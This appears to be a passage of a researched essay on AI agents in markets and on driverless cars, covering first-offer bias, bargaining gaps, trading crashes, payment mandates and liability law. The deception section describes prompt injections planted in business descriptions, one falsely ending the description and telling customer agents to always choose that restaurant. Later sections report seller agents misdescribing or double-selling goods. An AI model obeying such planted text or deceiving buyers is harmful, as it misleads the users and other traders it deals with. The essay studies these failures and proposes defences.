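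Longer lists of search results lowered welfare. When agents saw 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with reasoning set to the minimum) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a long list mainly gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did contact more businesses as the list grew, but this didn't improve its outcomes. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations clutter the agent's memory and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

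Agents strongly favored whichever proposal arrived first. They accepted it 60 to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which the researchers describe as a 10 to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first one. But a restaurant that can win orders by answering a second sooner has little reason to lower its prices or improve its food. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks for this bias before it measures anything else, because the choices of an agent that takes whatever comes first don't show how it weighs price against quality.

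### False credentials, fear and planted instructions

To study deception, Bansal and colleagues let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One version claimed false credentials, such as a place in the Michelin guide. Another falsely claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two others were prompt injections. The basic one falsely indicated that the description had ended, then instructed customer agents to always choose this restaurant. The strong one was a fake emergency alert saying that the health department had closed one competitor and that the FBI was investigating the others.

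The researchers counted the average number of payments that the manipulating business received, out of a possible three:

| Model | False credentials, popularity and fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | 1.6 payments for the strong version, restaurants only |
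| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B (small open models) | More payments, especially for false credentials and popularity | Often all the payments |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how widely models can differ but is only weak evidence about the agents people use now.

Counting how often a trick works can also hide how strong it is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matching products, added a one-sentence cue to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price rise measures what the cue is worth to the seller. The researchers tested seven models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, on headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the cues each won at least 95% of the choices and so looked equally strong,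 but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price.

One of the most valuable sentences in a product description was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the other product's description had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences report the same return rate. A seller who uses the first may be telling the truth, but the customer still pays extra because the agent misinterprets it.

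### Stronger and weaker negotiators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for under ten minutes each, about what they would like to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget. Claude agents then posted listings and bargained with one another on Slack, and nobody could step in until they had finished. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

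Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, participants were randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which one until the end. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

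On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Chance alone would seldom produce gaps this large (p = 0.030 and 0.015), and the median price was only $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price effects may be overstated if Opus also found better opportunities, because the models were assigned at random but the deals were not.

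Instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. So a user probably couldn't have made up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, these participants could compare results from all four markets, while an ordinary seller who gets $38 for a bike has no way to see that another agent would have got $65.

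The experiment has other limits. The volunteers all worked for the company that makes both models, and that company ran and published the study. The participants traded with colleagues for small sums, so they had little reason to cheat. In a market of strangers, the price gap might be larger, or deception might matter much more than bargaining skill.

### Which of the failures wrongs anyone

A restaurant that falsely claims a Michelin listing wrongs both the customer who pays because of it and the honest restaurant that loses the order. A more sceptical agent would have avoided the loss, but the restaurant is still to blame, just as an applicant who hides text in a CV is still to blame when the employer is careless.

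Bargaining is different because each side is allowed to press for a better price. The person who paid $65 for the bike agreed to the price through an agent, and the seller did not lie. People have always differed in how well they bargain, but now one company may supply the agents on both sides and know that one of them usually loses. If it charges more for the better negotiator, it seems to owe customers with the cheaper one at least a warning, because they are unlikely to notice the disadvantage themselves.

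An agent can make a bad purchase even when no one is trying to exploit it. One Anthropic employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The seller did nothing wrong, and neither does a restaurant that gets an order by answering messages quickly, so any complaint has to be against whoever built or configured the agent. But once sellers learn that agents take the first offer, they may exploit this by instantly sending a poor one. A developer that has measured the bias can foresee this, so it has a reason to fix the bias before that happens.

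### Careless and dishonest sellers in 2026

Sellers' agents can cause harm even when their principals want them to be honest. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and goods from a public sample of eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, the researchers gave the model being tested control of 20 agents and ran the market for another week. They ordinarily instructed agents to list only items they owned and to describe the items' condition truthfully, but in some runs they added instructions to make money by exploiting other traders.

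The table gives the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

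Much of the trouble under ordinary instructions looks like carelessness. All five models promised a single item to more than one buyer. The market did not reserve an item when the seller accepted an offer, so each agent had to keep track of its own promises. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, without telling the agents to break any rules, attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107.

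The models differed much more when instructed to cheat. GPT-5.4's attempts to overstate an item's condition rose from two to 677. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed, though GPT-5.4-mini listed goods it didn't own 22 times under each set of instructions. Cheating raised a tested agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of goods the seller never had.

A user who orders an agent to cheat deserves the blame when it does. But if the user asked for honesty and the agent promised the same tablet to two people, the buyer who missed out has a stronger complaint against the developer or the market's operator than against the user. Other studies suggest that instructions to be honest are a weak safeguard when agents are under pressure to sell. *Toolflation* (2026) cites one in which agents told to beat a rival and to be honest still claimed features that their products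 lacked. In another it cites, agents had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, and some models deceived the customers they served while others almost never did.

An agent can also ruin its own principal. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms sell the same product for a simulated year to customers who compared three of the firms and bought from the cheapest. Unlike Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, which had learned to keep prices high, many of these firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of the firms went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged about 3.4 times the cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and the price settled at about twice the cost. When customers compared all five firms, most firms failed with every model, even when all of them were instructed never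 to sell below cost. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the differences between models are large.

### Trading agents and a false headline

Deception can spread further when many agents read the same news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) shares in one company. Each sold all its shares after reading a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the hoax press release that, in 2000, cost the American technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

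In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, one fake headline crashed the price in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. Even without an attacker, when 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall, a crash the size of the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

American exchanges automatically pause trading in large stocks after sharp price movements, but this pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls outside the language model, an automatic freeze on orders and a fixed limit on losses, removed both effects. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. This gap may already matter, since the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000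 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

An agent's freedom to act on news may add to the danger. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed one month of American share prices. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when false stories replaced it. An agent that followed a fixed procedure earned 5.83% with the false stories and had much smaller swings. However, the comparison doesn't include a run of the second agent with real news, so it doesn't show how much the false stories cost that agent. The second agent also kept most of its money in cash, which would limit the damage from almost any mistake.

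Whoever plants a false story deserves most of the blame for a crash it causes. The agents' owners lose money because their agents sell too cheaply, and so do other investors who happen to be selling at the time. Those investors can do nothing about it, but a broker or developer can set a loss limit in ordinary code.

### Making the agent harder to exploit

The easiest defence is to write better instructions. Karten and colleagues tried this in a second market, where twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve buyers. One dishonest seller controlled up to nine of the accounts and described bad cars as good ones. Buyers rated the accounts, and when one of the dishonest seller's accounts fell below 0.3, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

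The ratings separated honest sellers, who stayed near a perfect score, from the false accounts, which fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the buyers' agents did not use the difference consistently, and with nine false accounts the dishonest seller took 10 to 17% of all revenue. The researchers then told the agents to check whether each price suited the claimed quality and whether the rating suited the description. With six false accounts, this cut the dishonest seller's share by about 30%. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, came close to breaking even.

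Karten and colleagues also trained a small model on the used-car market, adding false accounts as it improved. Its detection rate rose modestly, from 88% to 92%. A fixed model played the other traders during training, and the history of adversarial training in Go suggests that a seller who could adapt would look for whatever the trained buyer still misses.

Training can also improve bargaining. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller that talks privately to several buyers but has too few messages to bargain at length with all of them. Standard models tended to fix on an early high bid and stop looking for buyers with more money. A model trained with the profit from each deal as its reward learned to sound out more buyers and earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models. Some of the seller's gain comes from buyers who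 might have paid less. If both sides train their agents this way, much of the effort may cancel out.

If a customer's agent takes the first offer, its developer might be able to fix this without any training, by requiring the agent to collect, say, three offers before it can pay. This would add a short delay, and it would work only if the agent then compared the offers properly. The results on long lists give some reason to doubt that it would.

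### Changing the rules of the market

A market could make the same change for everyone with an offer window, holding all offers until a set time and then showing them together. No seller would gain by answering faster. It would also need to put the offers in random order, because Buecheler and colleagues found that models favour whichever option they read first. Random order is fair to the sellers, but a customer whose agent always takes the top offer still gets a random one. Bansal and colleagues documented the problem but did not test this remedy.

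Reputation works badly if a cheat can easily start again with a new account. In the used-car market, a new account had a rating of 0.8, while one that had been cheating for a while had 0.4 or 0.5. If the operator checked identities and tied every account to one person or firm, a seller couldn't escape a bad record by opening a new account. Starting new accounts at a lower rating would also remove the advantage of switching, but it would penalise honest newcomers. A warranty gives the cheat something to lose besides reputation, and *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which buyers can challenge the warranty on what they bought.

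Another remedy is to let buyers inspect the goods before a sale becomes final. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings in their second-hand market, assuming that every inspection revealed any missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer then refused the purchase. Agents told to cheat would have earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for agents with ordinary instructions. Real inspections miss things, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the effect of inspection than a forecast. In the simulation itself, buyers inspected the goods in almost all the deals for missing or misdescribed items and still confirmed the purchase. The simulated inspection returned only a quality value stored with the listing, and it would have to show the actual goods to have the recalculated effect. The market could prevent double promises even more simply, by reserving an item as soon as its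 seller accepts an offer.

Signed records address a different problem, proving what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses signed digital documents called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a mandate as permission for specific actions within a narrow scope, with an expiry date. For example, a user might allow an agent to spend up to 150 dollars on running shoes before Friday.

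According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, a purchase involves a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each of which can be open or closed. A user who won't be there for the purchase authorises the agent beforehand through open mandates. Once the agent has chosen something, the merchant signs the checkout, and the closed versions of both mandates include a digital fingerprint of that checkout. If anyone tries to use the payment mandate for a different checkout, the fingerprints don't match and verification fails.

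Payment mandates would help against the thief in the first section, who tricked a shopping agent into sending him a card number. A mandate for one pair of shoes would be much less useful to him because he could not use it for another purchase. But mandates do little about the other failures in these markets. If an agent believes a false claim about the shoes, or pays 140 dollars where a better negotiator would have paid 100, it has stayed within its permission, and the signatures show that the user authorised the bad purchase.

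### Who pays for a bad purchase

In the United States, the answer depends first on how the user paid. A legal summary on Mondaq sets out the rules:

| Payment | When it counts as authorised | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The user gave the agent the login or card details, even if the agent then exceeded its instructions | User |
| Consumer credit card | The agent had real or apparent authority | User, or the merchant if the user successfully disputes the goods |
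| Wire transfer or commercial payment order | The bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | User |

The bank rarely pays unless it ignored notice that the user had withdrawn the agent's permission, or broke its own security procedure. Credit cards protect users most, because users can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer then investigates and credits the user, and in practice the merchant bears the cost. A payment processor may also penalize or drop a merchant that has too many disputes.

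Suppose an agent pays 300 dollars for a coffee machine. If the seller falsely claimed that it grinds beans, a user who paid by credit card can dispute the purchase, and the seller will probably lose the money, which is the right result. A user who paid from a bank account would have to pursue the seller directly. The user has no such grounds for a dispute if the machine is as described but the seller's agent bargained the price up by 60 dollars, or if the user already owns an identical machine. The user may be tempted to claim falsely that the machine arrived in poor condition, and a successful claim would put the loss on a merchant who did nothing wrong.

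Another article on Mondaq calls many of these purchases "misauthorized", meaning that the user delegated something and the agent acted through a genuine system, but the result isn't what the user wanted. The merchant can point to a valid order, the payment firm to valid credentials, and the platform that runs the agent to the user's settings. The outcome of a dispute may then depend on who kept the best records. Large merchants can use their contracts to shift the risk to the platform, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

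Payment rules leave the dispute between the user and the platform to contract terms and lawsuits. Visa has begun requiring platforms to register, verify the user's instructions, keep the agent within the limits the user set, and preserve records. These requirements should reduce purchases that break an explicit limit, but they don't oblige the platform to pay when an agent stays within the limits and chooses badly.

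The platform is nevertheless best able to prevent such a purchase. It can select a model that resists false claims, make the agent compare offers, and ask the user to confirm unusual purchases. The user often can't tell that the agent has done badly, and the merchant can't see what the user wanted. Asking the user to confirm every purchase would make the service less convenient, as the first Mondaq summary notes, so a platform that bears none of the loss may ask too rarely. It would have more reason to ask if it had to refund part of the price when one question to the user would have prevented the purchase, as with a second snowboard.

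## Driverless cars and a rule for who caused a collision

Unlike someone who sends an agent to buy a coffee machine, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car has not chosen to use the AI system, and she could be injured or killed. The car also meets strategic agents all day, because drivers, cyclists and pedestrians decide how to move partly by guessing what it will do.

Companies often defend the safety of their driverless cars by counting the miles driven without a serious crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that counting miles can't be enough. They estimate the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. To show that its car was a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software that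 plans the car's movements.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision. A car that follows the rules can still be in one. For example, a car with traffic on every side can't escape if its neighbours steer into it. The rules interpret the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. In everyday terms, a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way, or drive carelessly past places where somebody could be hidden. Drivers should also avoid any crash that they can avoid without causing another.

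### A safe distance of 43 metres

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes more gently. The safe distance is the gap needed to prevent a collision even then:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking it must then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

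Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 10 metres, plus 0.4 metres because it is speeding up, and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 21.5²/8, or 57.8 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

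The answer depends heavily on what each driver may assume about the other:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 83 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values. The choice would affect blame as well as safety. For example, if the front car's braking limit is 8 m/s² and its driver brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child, the rule may blame him if the car behind hits him.

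### Why no collision follows if everyone complies

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. Each car then has a proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 3 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake at more than 8 m/s².

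In the worst case, when the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows, and the rear car speeds up for half a second before braking as gently as the rule allows. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking until then and is smallest either at the start or at the end. The gap is 43 metres at the start, and the formula leaves just enough room for both cars to stop without colliding, with more room to spare if either car behaves less extremely.

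The same argument covers the rest of the journey. The cars begin at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes dangerous, the proper response keeps them apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* reports a 2023 computer-checked proof of this result for one car following another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the idea to sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. When a driver cuts in from the next lane, the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe, so that driver must stop moving sideways. If the driver doesn't, the other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash.

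The proof holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than the limit, the rear car's brakes work as well as the formula assumes, even on ice, and distance and speed are measured accurately. Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the learned parts of the car that recognise objects can make mistakes, and that each of the many types of road situation needs its own rule and its own proof.

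Hasuo describes a way to use the rules before they cover every situation. A complicated controller, which may be a learned system, drives as long as some RSS condition holds. When the car is about to violate the conditions, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The complicated controller can then behave unpredictably without causing the kinds of crash the rules cover, as long as the car's sensors are right. Wang and Saxena's fixed loss limits similarly protected trading agents from outside the language model.

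### Collisions the rule leaves without a culprit

Under RSS, an agent is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. When two cars that can see each other collide, at least one must have failed to do so. Hasuo notes that this appeals to manufacturers, whose liability is hard to predict at present, because a car that followed the principles would not be responsible. Mobileye sells driving technology, so it had an interest in limiting liability this way, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the values in the formula.

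Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that there can be collisions with no clear culprit. Suppose car A follows car B at a safe distance. Car C is standing still ahead of B, where A can't see it. B swerves around C at the last moment, but A has no room to swerve and hits C. A was entitled to assume that B would keep a safe distance from whatever was in front of it, and B broke the rules by not doing so, but B didn't touch anyone.

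Something similar happened near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error sent a robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went around it. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The RSS definition points first to the SUV and the truck because they collided, although the stationary Waymo plainly helped cause the crash.

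The rule works better in the first section's example, where a building hid the pedestrian Alice from the blue car but not from the red one. RSS requires a car to allow for people it can't detect, unless they could only be there by behaving unreasonably. Blue should therefore have turned slowly enough to stop for somebody already in the road. If it didn't, it is responsible, even if it had no information about Alice. But red, which detected her and gave no warning, would not be responsible, because the rules cover how a car moves and not what it signals to others.

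### A car that everyone knows will stop

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as permitting cars to drive assertively but obliging them not to drive aggressively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did want to avoid timid driving, which confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. But their definition of responsibility applies only when there is a collision, which leaves it open to exploitation.

Suppose a human driver squeezes into the 43-metre gap, leaving the driverless car only 10 metres. He would be at fault if they collided, but the driverless car has to brake to prevent that, so he gains a place in the queue without being responsible for anything. Once the car restores its gap, another driver can do the same. On busy roads this may happen often even without malice, since human drivers commonly leave much smaller gaps than the formula requires.

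Pedestrians can exploit a cautious car too. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a meeting at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, so a pedestrian can step out in front of it without much fear if it has enough room to brake.

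Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 from crossing first and loses 10,000 if she is hit. If one human driver in a thousand would fail to stop, stepping out carries an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 1, so she waits. If the chance that a driverless car fails to stop is one in 100,000, her expected loss is only 0.1, so she steps out every time.

In the game of chicken, a player wins by convincingly committing to drive straight on. The maker of a driverless car has publicly committed to having it yield. This is a leader-follower game in which the maker, as leader, has chosen the losing rule because it is the only decent one.

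A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car isn't always exploiting it. At a marked crosswalk where she has priority, she is only using her legal right of way, and human drivers are the ones who have been taking more than their share. Millard-Ball, whose result comes from a model, thinks that driverless cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but also that their weak bargaining position could slow them down in cities and discourage people from using them.

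### Blocked robotaxis and more assertive software

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes drunk or angry people in San Francisco who stand in front of Waymos because the cars won't move when somebody is too close. In January, a man punched a Waymo's windows for six minutes and shouted at the three passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told them to stay inside. Nobody could take the wheel, and the company did not drive the car remotely. The car drove off by itself once the man stepped far enough away.

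In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors. The passenger later said he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet. He also knew the car's cameras were recording everything.

These anecdotes don't show how common such attacks are. The attackers are to blame, but the passengers bore the loss and could do little to prevent it. Waymo could do more. Its cars can't drive at a person to escape, but they could reverse when the road behind is clear, and the company could give its recordings to the police. If the recordings usually led to a fine or a charge, they might deter people who are encouraged by the car's braking.

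Waymo has also made its cars less deferential. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, recalls that they used to always let the other car go first when both reached a four-way stop together. Her article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, who says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck, for example.

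Ludwick gave traffic flow as the reason for the change, so it is weak evidence that exploitation was a serious problem. Still, a car that always waits at a four-way stop gives every other driver a reason to go first, and a more assertive car removes that reason. Assertiveness helps less against a driver who is sure the car will brake, because the car can bluff by edging forward but can't follow through.

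It also causes problems for people who weren't exploiting anyone. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo surprised him by starting to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. At the time, California police could not ticket a car without a driver, although the law was about to change.

Caution can contribute to accidents. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind or ran into a line of stopped cars that included it. In six of those, the Waymo was yielding to somebody. The Waymos' own mistakes were almost always ones of excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place.

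Most of the drivers who hit a Waymo from behind would be at fault under RSS too, and Waymo's overall safety record is good. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found about 65% fewer crashes last year, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). The two figures count different kinds of crashes, but both suggest that making the cars much more aggressive would put a real safety benefit at risk.

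### When both sides can take care

A pedestrian and the company that decides how its driverless car will respond can both make a collision less likely. Economists studied such cases long before driverless cars existed. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should try to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In 1973, John Prather Brown modelled the injurer and the victim as players in a game, each choosing how much care to take under a given legal rule.

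Suppose the expected harm at a crossing is 20 if nobody takes care. The maker can program its cars to slow down there, at a cost of 8, or the pedestrian can wait for a longer gap, at a cost of 3. Either precaution alone cuts the expected harm to 5, and both cut it to 4.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Maker only | 8 | 5 | 13 |
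| Pedestrian only | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The cheapest result is for the pedestrian alone to take care. If both do, the second precaution costs more than it saves.

Now suppose the maker always pays for the harm, and the payment fully makes up for an injury. The pedestrian gains nothing by spending 3 on care, so she doesn't. The maker can pay 20 for harm, or spend 8 on slowing its cars and pay 5 for harm. It slows its cars, and the total cost is 13.

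If the pedestrian's carelessness is a complete defence for the maker, she bears the whole harm whenever she is careless. Carelessness would then cost her 20 if the maker takes no care and 5 if it does. Waiting for the gap costs her 3 either way, so she waits. The maker then pays for the remaining harm of 5 and does not slow its cars, because doing so would raise its cost to 12. The total cost is 3 + 5 = 8, the lowest possible.

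A rule modelled on RSS would go further and excuse any maker whose cars had complied. If compliance doesn't require slowing down here, the pedestrian bears the harm whatever she does. She therefore still prefers to take care, and the total is again 8, but she now bears all of it. Under the previous rule, she bore 3 and the maker bore 5.

The difference also affects how much the maker uses its cars. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that people who owe nothing as long as they are careful have no reason to limit a risky activity. Suppose the maker could earn 4 by sending its cars over a second crossing like this one. If it must pay for the remaining harm of 5, it will avoid the crossing. If compliance excuses it from paying, it will use the crossing to earn the 4 and leave pedestrians with a cost of 8.

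### Pedestrians who cannot judge or bear the risk

All this assumes that the pedestrian can take care. *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a 9-year-old who darted into the street in front of a Santa Monica elementary school during the morning drop-off. The car braked hard, and the child escaped serious injury. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 3.5 metres from 10 mph.

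No legal defence will make such a child wait for a longer gap. If every pedestrian at the crossing were like that, the defence would free the maker from all liability, so the maker would not slow its cars and the children would bear a harm of 20. Making the maker always pay would reduce the total to 13, so in this case the defence gives the worst result instead of the best.

When pedestrians are mixed, the defence still gives the lower total as long as fewer than about 42% of them are unable to take care. That threshold doesn't account for fairness, since the maker gets the savings while children suffer the extra harm. A better rule would keep the defence where the pedestrian could have been careful and make the maker pay for harm to the others. With the same numbers, the maker would then choose to slow its cars wherever more than half of the pedestrians were children, as they might be outside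 a school in the morning.

RSS allows such a rule, because the limits on what a car may assume can depend on the place. In general, though, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle won't suddenly run out. This assumption is reasonable on many streets but much less so outside an elementary school.

Adults can misjudge the risk as well. Somebody who learned in 2024 that a Waymo always waits may be wrong after the next software update, and has no practical way of finding out in advance. The company knows what it has changed, and it can spread the cost of an injury over thousands of fares, while the person hit may lose years of income. One software improvement works in every car at every crossing, so the maker's cost per encounter may be well below the 8 in the example. These are good reasons to limit the defence to clear recklessness, such as stepping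 out on purpose to make a car brake.

### Insurer, company and person in the car under British law

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay people harmed when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. They don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. The Act was already in force when Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) appeared, and it covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

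A victim's carelessness reduces her compensation instead of cancelling it. In the example, halving an adult's compensation would still be enough to make her take care, since carelessness would cost her 10 and care would cost her 3. British courts also expect less care from a child than from an adult, so a 9-year-old may lose little or none of the compensation.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with who answers for the driving:

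| Party | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Insurer | Compensates victims first, then may recover the money |
| Authorised self-driving entity | Answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself |
| Licensed operator | Detects and deals with problems on journeys with nobody in charge |
| User-in-charge | Commits no offence through the car's own driving, but must take over when the car properly requests it |

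A user-in-charge is a person in the car who could control it but isn't doing so while an authorised feature is driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorisation to identify the features that make the vehicle self-driving. If a car is authorised only for a motorway feature, its owner isn't protected when they let another feature drive it through town.

An authorised entity would mostly face a regulator's fines and orders, or the loss of its authorisation, with criminal penalties for matters such as hiding safety information. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore simplifies slightly when it describes criminal liability as moving from the user to the authorised entity. The entity must also have the money to meet its obligations, and CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says that authorised entities and licensed operators have to show good repute and financial standing.

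This division of responsibility suits the parties' abilities fairly well. The victim can claim from an insurer, the person in the seat isn't responsible for software they can't inspect, and the company that can change the software is responsible for it. The weak point is the insurer's claim against the company. If the car was not defective and nobody else was at fault, the insurer can't recover the money, and the cost ends up in premiums. A robotaxi company that insures its own fleet would pay those premiums for its own driving, while a private owner would pay them for driving they don't control.

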